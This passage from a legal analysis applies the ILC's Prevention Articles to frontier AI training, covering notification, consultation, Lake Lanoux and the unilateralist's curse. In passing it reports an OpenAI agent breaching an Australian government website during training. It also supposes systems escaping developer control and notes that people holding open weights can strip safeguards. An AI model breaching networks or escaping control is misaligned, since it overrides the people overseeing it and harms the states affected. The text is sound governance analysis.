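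The ILC allowed duties to move with authority in one case, when a foreign ship passes through coastal waters. This exception does not apply directly to a data centre, because the data centre stays in place and State B keeps its full legal authority. But the reasoning behind the exception supports giving State A at least an equal share of the work.

State D becomes the source if the danger lies in the customer's use. Tran gives a similar example: a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on a model published by an American company. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the firm that runs it is fairly clearly responsible, but it is legally unsettled whether the American company is too. The same problem arises with any open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that others can download and run it. After publication, State A cannot recall the parameters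 or supervise the people who use them. Any authorization by State A would have to come before publication, and each state where someone runs the model would have its own duties afterward.

Australia responded to the Medicare breach before these questions were answered. In November 2026 its government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach and announced a regulator for AI safety. According to Information Age, the regulator will be able to penalise companies that do not rapidly report cybersecurity incidents or that refuse independent checks of their models. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* describes the planned reporting duty as immediate. The review also suggested making it a crime for companies to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their own models. That duty is close to due diligence, except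 that the victim state would impose it directly on a foreign company without having to ask the company's government to act.

This approach gives Australia more leverage than the Articles would, but only over companies with something to lose there. OpenAI published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), on 28 September and sent Kwon to Sydney a week later. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, according to The Straits Times. A developer with no business in Australia could ignore the regulator, and Australia would again have to turn to another government.

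### How many states could be the source?

The difficult combinations of States A, B, C and D are less common at the frontier than they might be, because a few countries have most of the developers and most of the computers. As the first section reported, the United States and China together produced almost nine in ten of the notable models of 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 AI supercomputers and places about 75% of their total performance in the United States and 15% in China. The dataset covers only part of the world's capacity, and a machine's location doesn't reveal who rents it. Even so, the figures make it likely that an American laboratory trains its largest models at home, in which case State A and State B are the same country.

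More countries have rules on frontier AI than can build it. The article that GCSP republished lists frameworks in China and the United Arab Emirates, laws in Brazil and South Korea, and guidance in the European Union and India. Several of these governments identify the most capable systems by the computation used to train them, typically around 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A country with such a law may not have developers who can reach that level. Some countries legislate because they expect to have such developers one day, others because they buy the systems and want them to be safe.

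Today, therefore, not every state is a possible source of an accident in frontier training. Perhaps a handful of countries could cause one. The claim that every state is a possible source is closer to the truth for dangers that come from using a capable model, because open-weight models can be copied and run in other countries. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the most capable models by about three months on average. That estimate is based on benchmark scores, which may not capture every dangerous skill, and the gap could widen again if developers stop publishing their strongest models. While the gap stays that short, a government could not count on a dangerous capability remaining in one or two countries for long. Someone who has a model's parameters can also remove the developer's safeguards.

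The two global dangers could therefore start in different places. An AI laboratory that loses control of a new system during training would most likely be in the United States or China. A group that uses a model to help make a pathogen could be almost anywhere with a suitable laboratory, and could use a model it downloaded the year before. State D matters more in the second case, and it may never have trained a model of its own.

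More countries may also choose to host frontier training. Information Age reports that Australia's cybersecurity agencies have called for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to train their models in the country, so that the government gains "access and influence" over them. This is a reasonable aim, since the government learned of a breach from an email in a public inbox. Hosting the training would also make Australia a state of origin under the Articles, with a duty to assess the training runs and warn all other states about them.

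For now, the danger has few sources, and every state is exposed to it. The Articles' distinction between source and victim describes the position of most governments, including Australia's, fairly well, since they face a danger they did not create and cannot stop. The distinction fails for the United States and China, each of which can create the danger and would suffer if the other did. It would fail for many more countries if training became much cheaper, or if open-weight models matched the most dangerous capabilities of frontier models.

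## Could notification and consultation work if every state is affected?

Suppose a company in State A plans to train a model more capable than any before it. State A assesses the risk and finds a small chance that the system will escape the company's control and cause a disaster that reaches every country. Under the Prevention Articles, State A has to notify the other 192 members of the United Nations, wait for their replies, consult any that ask, and keep them informed during training.

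A state can send a notification to 192 embassies in a morning. Waiting for responses, consulting the other states, and deciding what to tell so many governments are harder.

### What State A would have to send

The International Law Commission expects the technical information accompanying the assessment under Article 8 to include raw data, such as statistics and fact sheets, and the analysis that led State A to conclude there was a risk. For a training run, this could mean test results from the company's previous model, the planned amount of computation, a description of what the system will be able to reach on the internet, and the reasoning from these facts to the estimate of danger. State A only has to pass on information that someone has developed in relation to the activity, so it need not commission new studies for State B.

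The duty also covers data that State A obtains after the first notice. This matters more for a model than for a pesticide plant, because an engineer can work out how much of a chemical a tank will hold before it is built, while developers often discover what a model can do only by training and testing it. The first notice would therefore be largely a forecast, and the most useful information would come during the training run.

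Article 12 covers the exchange of information while an activity is under way. It sets no schedule, but a state must share relevant information when it has some, quickly enough for the others to consult or protect themselves. The duty applies in both directions, so if State B's cybersecurity agency finds an unfamiliar AI agent on a government network, it should tell State A. In principle, 192 governments could notice things that one developer misses. But Australia learned of the Medicare breach from the developer, which is a reason not to expect too much of this.

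Article 13 also requires states to inform the public and hear its views, and for a shared AI risk the public is everyone. The International Law Commission lets each state choose the means, from the media to public hearings, and suggests that State A can reach people abroad through their own governments. It also expects a government that receives a notice to inform its own public before it replies. State B and the other 191 states therefore each have to hold some kind of public discussion before they answer.

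### How the numbers grow

Each state of origin has 192 others to notify, so the number of notifications is 192 times the number of sources.

| States planning one hazardous run each | Notifications |
|---|---|
| 1 | 192 |
| 2 | 384 |
| 5 | 960 |
| 193 | 37,056 |

The last row is a theoretical limit, because only a few countries can train frontier models today. But the table counts only one run per state, and major changes to a run also need new authorization. If five states each approved four runs or major changes a year, they would have to send 3,840 notifications a year.

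Consulting every state would take much more work than notifying them. Article 9(1) lets any state at risk request consultations, even if it only wants an unclear passage in the notice explained. If all 192 asked, and State A's experts spent two days with each in turn, the talks would take 384 days. The Articles would also allow State A to invite everyone to one meeting instead. But Article 9's only guidance on procedure is that the states should agree at the start on a reasonable time frame. It has no rules on who would chair a meeting of 193 governments, or on how 192 of them would settle on a common request.

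### The six-month wait

Article 8(2) allows up to six months for replies, which the International Law Commission thought would generally give a government time to evaluate the data and reach its own conclusion. If State B is the only state at risk and answers in two weeks, State A can decide then without waiting the full six months.

With 192 states at risk, State A has to wait for the slowest. The ILC did not say whether a state of origin may decide once most of the others have answered, but the natural reading is that it may not. Suppose each government has a 95% chance of answering early, independently of the others. The chance that all 192 do so is 0.95¹⁹², or about one in 19,000. Even at 99% each, the chance is only about one in seven. The maximum wait would therefore become the normal one. Any government could cause it by staying silent, whether it disliked the run or had nobody to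 read the notice.

Epoch AI found in 2026 that the lead on its capabilities index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, lasted a median of about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change hands three or four times during State A's six-month wait. If a government replied in the sixth month, the test results in the notice would be for a model that several others had since overtaken.

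This comparison somewhat overstates the delay, because the seven weeks are the interval between leading releases and don't measure how long a company spends preparing a run. A company that needs months to obtain computers and data could file its assessment at the beginning, so that the wait overlaps with its preparation. State A could also authorize a programme of runs below a stated level of risk, since the ILC leaves states free to choose the form of authorization. Only a run that went beyond the limits would then need a new notice. It would be difficult to write limits that are still meaningful after a year of progress.

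The United States has chosen a much shorter period for its own checks. GCSP describes an executive order of June 2026 that directs federal agencies to design a voluntary framework, under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The order rejects mandatory licensing, so the framework has no permit that could be delayed while other states reply. If training is the hazardous activity, State A also has to notify other states before training starts, and a check before release comes too late to prevent an accident like the Medicare breach.

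States could agree to answer within 30 days, since the Articles set only an upper limit on the response time. That would suit developers better but leave a small foreign ministry little time to find someone who could judge the assessment. A shorter deadline makes sense only if governments without experts can borrow them.

### Asking State A to stop

State A might send no notice because it thinks the run is harmless or doesn't regard training as a hazardous activity. If State B then asks for notice under Article 11, State A has to take what the International Law Commission calls a "second look" at its assessment, and consult State B if the two still disagree.

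During those consultations, State B can ask State A to suspend the run. Article 11(3) gives this power only to states that asked for a notice and were refused. A state that received a proper notice gets the waiting period, but no express right to have the run halted once it has begun. A government that wants to avoid interruptions to its developers' work therefore has a good reason to notify.

State A has to suspend "where appropriate" and "for a reasonable period", and the ILC defined neither phrase. A training run is easy to interrupt because the developer can save the model partway through and resume later, though its computers would sit idle and it would lose ground to competitors. However, Article 11 doesn't limit how many states may request a suspension. If State B obtained a two-month pause and State C then asked for another, State A would have to consider that request as well. Good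 faith presumably rules out a series of requests meant to end the project, but State A would have to argue that case by case.

The greater obstacle is evidence. The International Law Commission requires a "serious and substantiated belief" from a state that invokes Article 11. Washington State's farmers could see the damage from the Trail smelter, but a training run happens inside a data centre. Most of the evidence about its dangers is held by the company and perhaps State A. State B could point to scientific assessments of frontier AI in general, but State A would answer that these don't show that this particular run is dangerous. A state that could cite a previous incident would have a stronger case. After June 2026, for example, Australia could document what an agent had done during one company's training and ask what had changed before the next run.

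### What State A could keep secret

The exceptions in Article 14 for national security, industrial secrets and intellectual property cover most of what makes a frontier model valuable, including its parameters, its training methods and much of its data. Some test results would also qualify, because a report explaining exactly how a model found a way into a power grid, or which step in making a pathogen it helped with, would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

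The International Law Commission (ILC) meant the exception in Article 14 to be narrow, and State A would still have to give the other states a general description of the danger. For the training run, it could leave out the model's design but would have to disclose the danger of losing control of the system, what the system might then be able to do, and how far the damage could spread. State B could start planning with that information, but it couldn't judge whether State A's estimate is right, and no provision lets anyone inspect what State A held back. The ILC acknowledged that the article relies on good faith.

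The more states a danger threatens, the less each of them is likely to learn about it. If State B were the only state at risk, State A could share sensitive test results with a few of State B's officials under a confidentiality agreement. A document sent to 192 governments will reach State A's rivals, so State A would have to write it as if it were going to be published. State A could reasonably withhold details from so many governments, but they would be right to think they had been told too little.

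### One address for 192 governments

Article 4 offers a partial answer. Under it, the states concerned must seek help from competent international organizations "as necessary", and one of these could be the channel that the International Law Commission suggested for information that matters to many states. Each source state would then send one notice for the organization to distribute. Five sources would send five notices instead of 960, and if every state were a source, they would send 193 in total.

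Besides forwarding messages, an organization could hold a single consultation, gather the replies into one document, and employ specialists for governments that have none. Such expertise is expensive. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 commentary by Lee and Hedlin, puts the budget of the British government's AI Security Institute at almost $90 million. Most states would probably never build anything similar. The organization's specialists might also read material that State A would not send to its rivals, and tell the other governments whether the public description was fair. The Articles don't provide for that, so states would have to agree on it separately.

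Article 4 has limits. An organization can help only as far as its constitution allows, and the International Law Commission (ILC) made clear that the Articles do not oblige organizations to respond. The ILC's remark about large numbers of states also concerns Article 12, which covers the exchange of information once an activity is under way. For the first notice, the ILC assumed that governments would use diplomatic channels, though it left them free to choose. State A could notify through an organization, but this would not shorten the six months.

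The notification system for nuclear accidents provides a working model. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government announced the accident only two days later, after instruments in Sweden had detected the fallout. That September, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had already existed for almost 30 years.

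The Convention applies when an accident could send radioactive material into another country in amounts that matter for safety there. The state where the accident happens must immediately notify the IAEA and, directly or through the IAEA, the states that may be affected. The IAEA then informs its members, the parties to the Convention and any other state in danger, and gives further details on request. The IAEA and each party must name a contact point that is available at all hours.

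The notifying state must also supply a specified set of facts, which the International Law Commission quotes in its Commentary on Article 17. The right-hand column below lists what an equivalent notice about AI might contain.

| Required after a nuclear accident | Possible equivalent for an AI incident |
|---|---|
| Time, place and nature of the accident | When it began, when the developer noticed, and what the system did |
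| Facility or activity involved | The model, and the training run or service |
| Cause, if known, and likely development | Which safeguard failed, and whether the system is still active |
| Form and quantity of the release | Whether agents or model parameters got out, and how many copies exist |
| Weather and water conditions | Networks and cloud services through which it could spread |
| Results of monitoring | Traces that other governments should look for in their own systems |
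| Protective measures outside the site | Accounts closed, weaknesses repaired, warnings to operators |
| Predicted behaviour of the release over time | What the system is likely to do next |

Most rows apply easily to AI. The last row is harder to apply because physicists can calculate how fallout will decay, whereas the developer of an escaped system may no longer be able to predict its behavior. The threshold is also harder to apply. Instruments can measure a release of radiation, but governments would first have to agree on what counts as an AI incident. The article that GCSP republished proposes a list that includes theft of a model's parameters, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failures of biological safeguards and a significant loss of control.

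A more basic limit is that the Convention deals with accidents. It corresponds to Article 17, on emergencies, and doesn't oblige a state to notify the world before it builds a reactor. One state sends out information, and nobody has to balance interests or wait for replies. The IAEA's experience supports having a single contact point for warnings about AI, but it offers much less guidance on how to collect the views of 192 governments before a training run starts.

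### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Several international bodies already work on AI, and states could give one of them the IAEA's role. The United States and China are instead setting up a channel between themselves. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. China's foreign ministry then said the two leaders had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House gave a similar account but called the technology "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*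 (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue was to meet by November.

On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would also compare methods of testing advanced models before release. Such comparisons would be closer to the exchange of information in Article 12 than a hotline is. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. Bessent later said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, could find no written statement of this understanding. In late November there was still no public sign that the incident channel was operating.

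Much depends on details that the governments have not published. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether the text defines an incident and who will be at each end of the line. The same article cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that if one country's AI agents got into the other's critical infrastructure, it is unclear how its government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. The ILC wanted notification so that states at risk could protect themselves. Between two nuclear powers, a quick message might also prevent retaliation.

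Both governments may have little to send, however. Lee and Hedlin argue that companies in neither country currently supply the information the channel would need. No US federal law specifically requires companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and the main federal centre for testing AI has a budget of only $15 million a year. China's government has wide authority over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies and has no central body for AI safety. Article 7 assumes that a state has an authority able to evaluate a risk assessment. A government without one could not produce the notice that Article 8 requires, whatever channel it used.

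The channel would also serve very few of the states at risk. If the United States and China were the only possible sources and each did one run, the Articles would require 384 notifications, and a line between the two capitals would carry two of them. The other 191 governments would depend on what Washington and Beijing chose to pass on. A body for all states would face resistance from at least the United States, since VOA reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. An office that only forwarded warnings might avoid that objection, but a compulsory six-month wait would not.

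Even between the United States and China, a hotline lasts only as long as both governments want it. Beijing suspended an earlier hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. They agreed to restore it in November 2023 but rarely used it afterward.

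## May a state go ahead when others object?

Suppose State A has sent its notices about the training run, waited six months and consulted every government that asked, but forty of them still want the run stopped. Article 9(3) of the Prevention Articles allows State A to authorize it anyway. State A could do so even if all 192 other states objected, because the number of objections has no legal effect under the Articles.

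### What Article 9(3) allows

Article 9(3) applies when consultations "fail to produce an agreed solution", so State A must have tried to reach one. The International Law Commission (ILC) rules out talks that State A holds as a formality, with no real intention of satisfying the others. It cites the ICJ's *North Sea Continental Shelf* judgment, which held that negotiations are not meaningful if one side insists on its own position without contemplating any change. The same standard applies to State B. The talks are about preventive measures, so a government that wants the run cancelled is asking for more than Article 9 is meant to provide.

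If the talks fail, State A "shall nevertheless take into account the interests" of the states at risk. The ILC calls this a measure of "self-regulation". State A has heard the others' concerns and so should be better able to respect them, but it decides for itself how much weight to give them.

The words "in case it decides to authorize the activity" imply that a state may go ahead when others object. The International Law Commission makes this explicit in its Commentary, explaining that if State A could not proceed, the states at risk would in effect have a veto.

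If State A goes ahead, it does so "without prejudice to the rights of any State likely to be affected". The ILC does not list these rights. Other parts of the Commentary suggest that State B could still claim that State A failed to exercise due diligence. State B could also argue that international law prohibits the activity, despite having relied on Articles that cover only lawful activities. Article 15 gives people injured abroad access to State A's courts on the same terms as its own residents.

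If State A goes ahead over objections, it still has its other duties, including due diligence under Article 3 and emergency plans and warnings under Articles 16 and 17. If the company breaks the terms of its permit, State A must act, if necessary by withdrawing the permit. State A must also consult again if a state at risk asks for talks during the run.

During the drafting, a question arose in the UN General Assembly's legal committee about whether balancing interests would weaken the duty of due diligence. According to the International Law Commission's record of its 2000 session, the Special Rapporteur answered that the balance only defined the duty "in a mutually acceptable manner" and took nothing away from it. This is a good answer when the states agree, but if they disagree, no balance is mutually acceptable and State A has to rely on its own view of which measures are appropriate.

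A failure of due diligence does not make the project prohibited. The International Law Commission explains in its Commentary on Article 1 that State A might be responsible for breaking its duty, but that the activity would remain lawful. State B's complaint would be about the missing safeguards.

### The lake in the Pyrenees

The ILC relied on an arbitration between France and Spain when it refused the states at risk a veto. According to the Arbitral Tribunal's *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957), the lake lies in France and drains into the River Carol, which flows about 25 kilometres through France before it reaches Spain. Spanish farmers used the river for irrigation. Under an 1866 agreement, each country kept sovereignty over the water on its own side but had to give notice of works that might change a shared river's course or volume.

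From 1917 the French authorities studied plans to send the lake's water the other way, into the Ariège and on to the Atlantic. Spain asked France not to proceed without its agreement, and in 1920 the French foreign ministry replied that the question could be settled only with Spain's consent. After several changes to the plans, France offered in 1953 to return only as much water as Spanish users needed, and to pay compensation. In 1954 it adopted a proposal by the power company Electricité de France to return the full amount. A dam would raise the lake's capacity from 17 to 70 million cubic metres, the diverted water would generate electricity, and a tunnel would bring an equal amount from the Ariège back to the Carol before the border.

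France then guaranteed at least 20 million cubic metres a year and offered a joint commission to supervise the works. In March 1956 it also offered to time the flow to suit Spanish irrigation and to keep a reserve for dry years. Spain refused any plan that took the lake's water out of its natural course. France resumed work that April, and in November the two governments agreed on the question for the arbitrators.

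Spain's main worry was that the French plan would make the Carol's flow, until then natural, depend on decisions made in France. It argued that both the 1866 agreement and international custom required France to obtain Spain's consent first.

The Arbitral Tribunal found for France. It reasoned that a duty to obtain consent would be an essential restriction on sovereignty, which it would accept only on "clear and convincing evidence". Under such a duty, if two states could not agree, the state with authority over the works would lose its right to act because of the "unconditional and arbitrary opposition of another State". The Tribunal found that states usually preferred a milder duty, to negotiate without having to reach agreement. For example, a first draft of a 1923 convention on hydraulic power had made agreement compulsory, but the final version did not. The 1866 agreement was also evidence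 against a duty to obtain consent, since its notice requirement would have served no purpose if consent had been necessary.

France still had to notify Spain, even if it claimed that its works would do no harm, because the arbitrators held that Spain was the sole judge of its own interests. France also had to consider all of Spain's interests, including those that were not legal rights, and satisfy them as far as its own interests allowed. A state that broke off talks without justification, or systematically refused to consider the other side's proposals, could face sanctions. The arbitrators wrote that "France is entitled to exercise her rights; she cannot ignore Spanish interests." Article 9(3) makes this principle a general rule.

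The facts made it easy to refuse Spain a veto. The Carol would carry as much water into Spain as before, and Spain had not alleged pollution or any abnormal risk. The Arbitral Tribunal noted that the works were wholly in France and would have most of their effects there. It also mentioned a possible principle against altering a river so as to cause serious harm downstream, but did not need to rule on it because the plan would not alter the river at the border. France had claimed a right to act without consent only where the neighbour's interests "do not suffer serious prejudice". The award therefore gives little guidance on a state that exposes others to a disaster.

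One passage does help State A, in which the arbitrators observed that technology gives states more and more ways to break their promises, and that so far this had not obliged them to ask permission from the states they might threaten. But the passage was about deliberate abuse, namely Spain's fear that France might one day cut off the water. The arbitrators thought this improbable, partly because it would have dried out France's own farms too. A developer can lose control of an AI system without intending any harm, and the prospect of being harmed too does not prevent accidents.

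### "At its own risk"

The International Law Commission's *Report of the Working Group on International Liability for Injurious Consequences* (1996) contains an earlier version of the rule, under which the state of origin could "proceed with the activity at its own risk" if consultations failed. The 1996 draft permitted this more clearly than the 2001 text does, but it also provided for compensation or other relief if the activity caused significant harm abroad, even though the activity was lawful. The states would negotiate the amount on the principle that the victim should not bear the entire loss, taking into account factors such as how carefully the state of origin had acted and how far the affected state had shared in the activity's benefits.

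The phrase is missing from the 2001 Articles, probably because the ILC had by then set compensation aside to deal only with prevention. Under the 1996 draft, State A would have had to negotiate compensation with State B for a run that went wrong, even if State A had supervised the company perfectly. Under the 2001 Articles, State A breaks its duty only if it fails to take due care.

A state that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to count that harm before it decides. That incentive works for harm such as a burst tank, but not for a loss too large to repay. Suppose State A hopes to gain 100 units of value from its training run, and the run has a one in a thousand chance of causing each of the 192 other states a loss of 1,000. Each of those states then faces an expected harm of 1. If the disaster happened, State A would owe 192,000, or 1,920 times what it had hoped to gain.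 It could not pay, and would probably be in ruins itself.

### The case for a veto and the case against

Apart from sovereignty, the main argument for Article 9(3) is economic development. The International Law Commission noted that the activities it had in mind are lawful and normally important to the economy of the state of origin. Several governments made this argument during the drafting, and the Special Rapporteur proposed a preamble partly to accommodate the right to development. The Commission's record for 2000 includes a comment that his text favoured freedom of action too heavily. The adopted preamble keeps that freedom but calls it "not unlimited".

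The ILC also worried about obstruction, because it drew from *Lake Lanoux* the lesson that a state at risk might paralyse negotiations in bad faith. This worry grows with the number of states. If each of 192 governments could stop the run, a rival could block it to protect its own laboratories, and a poor state could sell its consent. A single refusal would also deprive other countries of anything they stood to gain.

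These reasons are strong when the harm is local and can be repaired. If State A wrongly allows the pesticide plant, State B can bring a claim, the company can pay, and the river will usually recover. In its Commentary, the International Law Commission prefers prevention because compensation often cannot restore what was lost. After a permanent, worldwide disaster, the rights that Article 9(3) preserves would be useless.

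The argument from sovereignty is also weaker when a risk is shared. State A can fairly claim to decide what happens in a data centre on its territory. But the run would also put State B's territory at risk, and State B has the same claim to decide what happens there.

State A also judges its own case, because its authority evaluates the assessment and, if talks fail, its government weighs everyone else's interests against its own. A member of the International Law Commission pointed out in 2000 that a state of origin might be inclined not to assess a project very thoroughly, since finding a significant risk would bring further obligations. State A has a similar incentive to favour itself when it weighs the interests. Another suggestion in that debate was a joint body to check, among other things, that the balance of interests was being maintained, but Article 9 does not provide for one.

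A defender of the rule could reply that anyone can claim a small chance of catastrophe, and that a state should not have to abandon a valuable project because of a claim nobody can test. The Commentary offers this some support, since its passages on precaution call for stricter safeguards but give other states no right to stop the project.

On balance, the case against giving every state a veto is convincing, even for a shared risk. But it does not show that State A should decide alone, because requiring the votes of many states to stop a run would also prevent one obstructive government from blocking it. *Lake Lanoux* allows for such a rule, since the arbitrators accepted that states sometimes agree to exercise authority jointly, although they considered this exceptional. A later section compares how treaties have arranged such decisions.

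### Weighing the interests

The International Law Commission said that the factors in Article 10 should let the states compare the costs and benefits of a particular case.

Factor (a) is the degree of risk, weighed against the means of preventing, reducing or repairing the harm. A high risk may be acceptable if good safeguards exist or the damage can be repaired. Harm from a loss of control may be impossible to repair, and nobody can be sure that the safeguards will work, so this factor counts heavily against the run.

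Factor (b) compares the project's overall advantages for the state of origin with the potential harm to the state at risk. The ILC cites a 1927 German case about the waters of the Danube, between Württemberg and Prussia on one side and Baden on the other. The court held that it had to consider both the injury to one side and how that injury compared with the other side's advantage. On this approach, a large enough benefit to State A can justify considerable harm to State B.

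Factor (c) concerns the environment, and the ILC discusses precaution mainly under this factor. An AI system that shut down power grids would harm people more than the environment, but the narrow scope of factor (c) matters little because the ILC also calls for precaution under Article 3, where it is not limited to the environment.

Factor (d) concerns who is willing to pay for prevention. The International Law Commission starts from the principle that the operator or the state of origin bears the cost. If the states at risk contribute, it may be reasonable to expect more expensive measures that go beyond the essential ones.

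Factor (e) covers the project's economic viability and its alternatives. According to the ILC, prevention should not cost so much that the activity stops being viable. This is sensible for a smelter but odd for an activity that could cause a worldwide disaster, since it could count against strict safeguards when they were both expensive and necessary. Moving the activity elsewhere might protect a river, but it doesn't help if the harm would reach everyone from any location. Doing it "by other means", such as training the model without internet access, could help.

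Factor (f) concerns the standards that the state at risk applies at home. A government that lets its own companies take the same risks has a weak case against State A. Most of the 192 other states have no frontier AI developers to regulate, and in such cases the ILC refers to standards in other regions or international standards.

### Adding up the harm

State A's training run has a benefit of 100 and an expected harm of 1 to each of the 192 other states. Whether it passes the balance depends on what is counted.

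| What State A weighs | Benefit | Expected harm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own gain against the harm to State B only | 100 | 1 | +99 |
| Its own gain against the harm to all 192 states | 100 | 192 | −92 |
| The same, if each of the 192 also gains 0.8 | 253.6 | 192 | +61.6 |

If State A balances its gain against the harm to each state separately, the run passes all 192 comparisons. It would keep passing until the harm to each state reached 100, a total of 19,200. The method also affects factor (d). Suppose extra safeguards would cost 60 and halve the risk. State B would never pay 60 to avoid an expected harm of 0.5, but the safeguards would reduce the total expected harm to the 192 states by 96.

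Article 10 does not expressly require State A to add up the harms to different states. Factor (b) refers to harm to "the State likely to be affected", in the singular, and each state can ask for its own consultations. The German court also compared the advantage to one side with the injury to the other. A government could rely on these points to justify considering each objection separately.

The better reading is that the harms to all the affected states must be added together. Article 2(e) defines "State likely to be affected" to cover every state at risk, and the International Law Commission uses the plural when it explains factor (b). Its 1996 draft of the same factor referred to harm for "the States likely to be affected". That draft had no definition covering several states, so the singular in 2001 probably reflects the new definition and not a change of mind. Article 10 also requires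 states to consider "all relevant factors and circumstances", and it is hard to see how the number of countries in danger could be irrelevant.

It is less clear whether gains to other states count. Factor (b) mentions only advantages for the state of origin. The 1996 draft counted benefits to the affected state when the two states negotiated compensation, but not when they balanced interests beforehand. This suggests that the ILC considered shared benefits and left them out of the balancing stage. But the list in Article 10 is open, and the ILC allows the parties to consider any other factor they see as relevant. If State B agrees that it would gain from the model, the two states may count that gain.

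If State B does not agree, State A should not be able to settle the matter by announcing that everyone will gain 0.8. In *Lake Lanoux*, Spain was the sole judge of its own interests, and by that reasoning State B can decide whether a promised benefit is worth anything to it. The arbitrators noted that France had offered extra water, which Spain did not want, but they treated the offer as evidence that France had considered Spain's interests. France was also offering something specific and measurable, while the benefits of an untrained model are a forecast by the state that wants to train it.

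The total also does not show who gains. In the third row of the table, each of the 192 states still loses 0.2 on balance. State A could pay each of them 0.2, or 38.4 in total, and keep 61.6, but Article 10 does not require it to. The gains might also be uneven. If 48 states gained 3.2 each and the other 144 gained nothing while carrying the full risk, the run would pass by the same margin.

Even if State A adds up the harms, leaves out the doubtful gains, and finds that the run's harms exceed its gains by 92, the Articles do not clearly oblige it to refuse the permit. Article 9(2) requires the states to seek a solution based on a fair balance, but if they fail to find one, Article 9(3) requires State A only to take the others' interests into account. State B could argue that a government does not do so in good faith if it approves a project whose expected harm to others is almost twice its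 own gain. State A could reply that its safeguards had already reduced the risk as far as possible, and that an expected harm of 1 per state was only a guess about a disaster that has never happened.

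## What changes when several states can each create the risk?

The example so far has involved only one state, State A, with a dangerous training run to authorize. If five states each plan one, the Prevention Articles treat the runs as five separate cases, as they would five chemical plants. Treating them separately matters for the chance that some government goes ahead by mistake, the total danger, and how much a government's fear for its own people holds it back.

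### The most optimistic government decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, introduce what they call the unilateralist's curse with a hypothetical in which any of the twenty most technologically advanced countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen conclude that the dangers outweigh the benefits, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, and the temperature drops by almost a degree for everyone. When several parties can each do something that affects all of them, whether it happens depends on the party with the most favorable view of it.

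In their model, every party wants what is best for everyone. If the parties are states, each one estimates the project's value to the world with some random error. Suppose the true value is negative, and each state has a probability p of wrongly judging it positive. If the errors are independent, the chance that all n states avoid the mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.1, that chance is 10% for one state, 19% for two, 41% for five and 65% for ten.

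Governments' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because officials read the same scientific reports and laboratories run similar tests. The middle column below shows the results if all the states reach the same judgement half the time, right or wrong, and judge independently the rest of the time.

| States able to go ahead | Independent judgements | Same judgement half the time | Always the same judgement |
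|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 38% | 10% |

Correlated judgments make it less likely that at least one state wrongly goes ahead, but more likely that all of them do. If each of five states has a 10% chance of wrongly going ahead and their errors are independent, all five will do so once in 100,000 cases. If they always judge alike, all five will do so 10% of the time, and no government with its own laboratory will be left to object.

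The unilateralist's curse can arise without selfishness or bad faith, so the Articles' good-faith requirement cannot remove it. Article 6 leaves each permit to a national authority. Bostrom and colleagues consider a rule of deferring to national law and conclude that it would recreate the problem between nations, because the nation with the highest opinion of the project is the most likely to allow it. Article 9(3) then lets that nation's decision stand.

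The consultations should help somewhat. Bostrom and colleagues treat sharing data and reasoning as the first safeguard, though they note that people often still disagree after a full briefing. A state that is alone in its optimism can also take this as evidence that it has overestimated the project's value. In an auction, the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth, so a sensible bidder lowers the bid. By the same reasoning, a state should ask what it ought to believe if every other capable state has judged the project harmful. In one worked example, where both the true values and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a state should act on any estimate above zero if it is the only one able to act. The threshold for each state rises to 0.54 if two can act, and to 1 if four can.

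Article 9(3) requires State A to take account of the other states' interests, but not to doubt its own estimate of the risk. State A could list every interest correctly and still be wrong about how likely the disaster is.

A majority vote would approve far fewer bad projects than letting each state decide alone. If five states judge independently and each errs 10% of the time, a majority wrongly approves a bad project in fewer than 1% of cases, while at least one state does so in 41%. If the states share a judgement half the time, the majority errs in about 5% of cases. If any state could veto a project, five states with the same error rate, judging independently, would block a good one 41% of the time. The International Law Commission was therefore right to refuse a veto, but Article 9(3) has the opposite fault because it lets a state go ahead alone.

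Who votes also matters. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among only those able to act could favour the project, because some states may have chosen not to acquire that ability, thinking it a bad idea. A vote on frontier AI limited to countries with frontier laboratories would have this bias.

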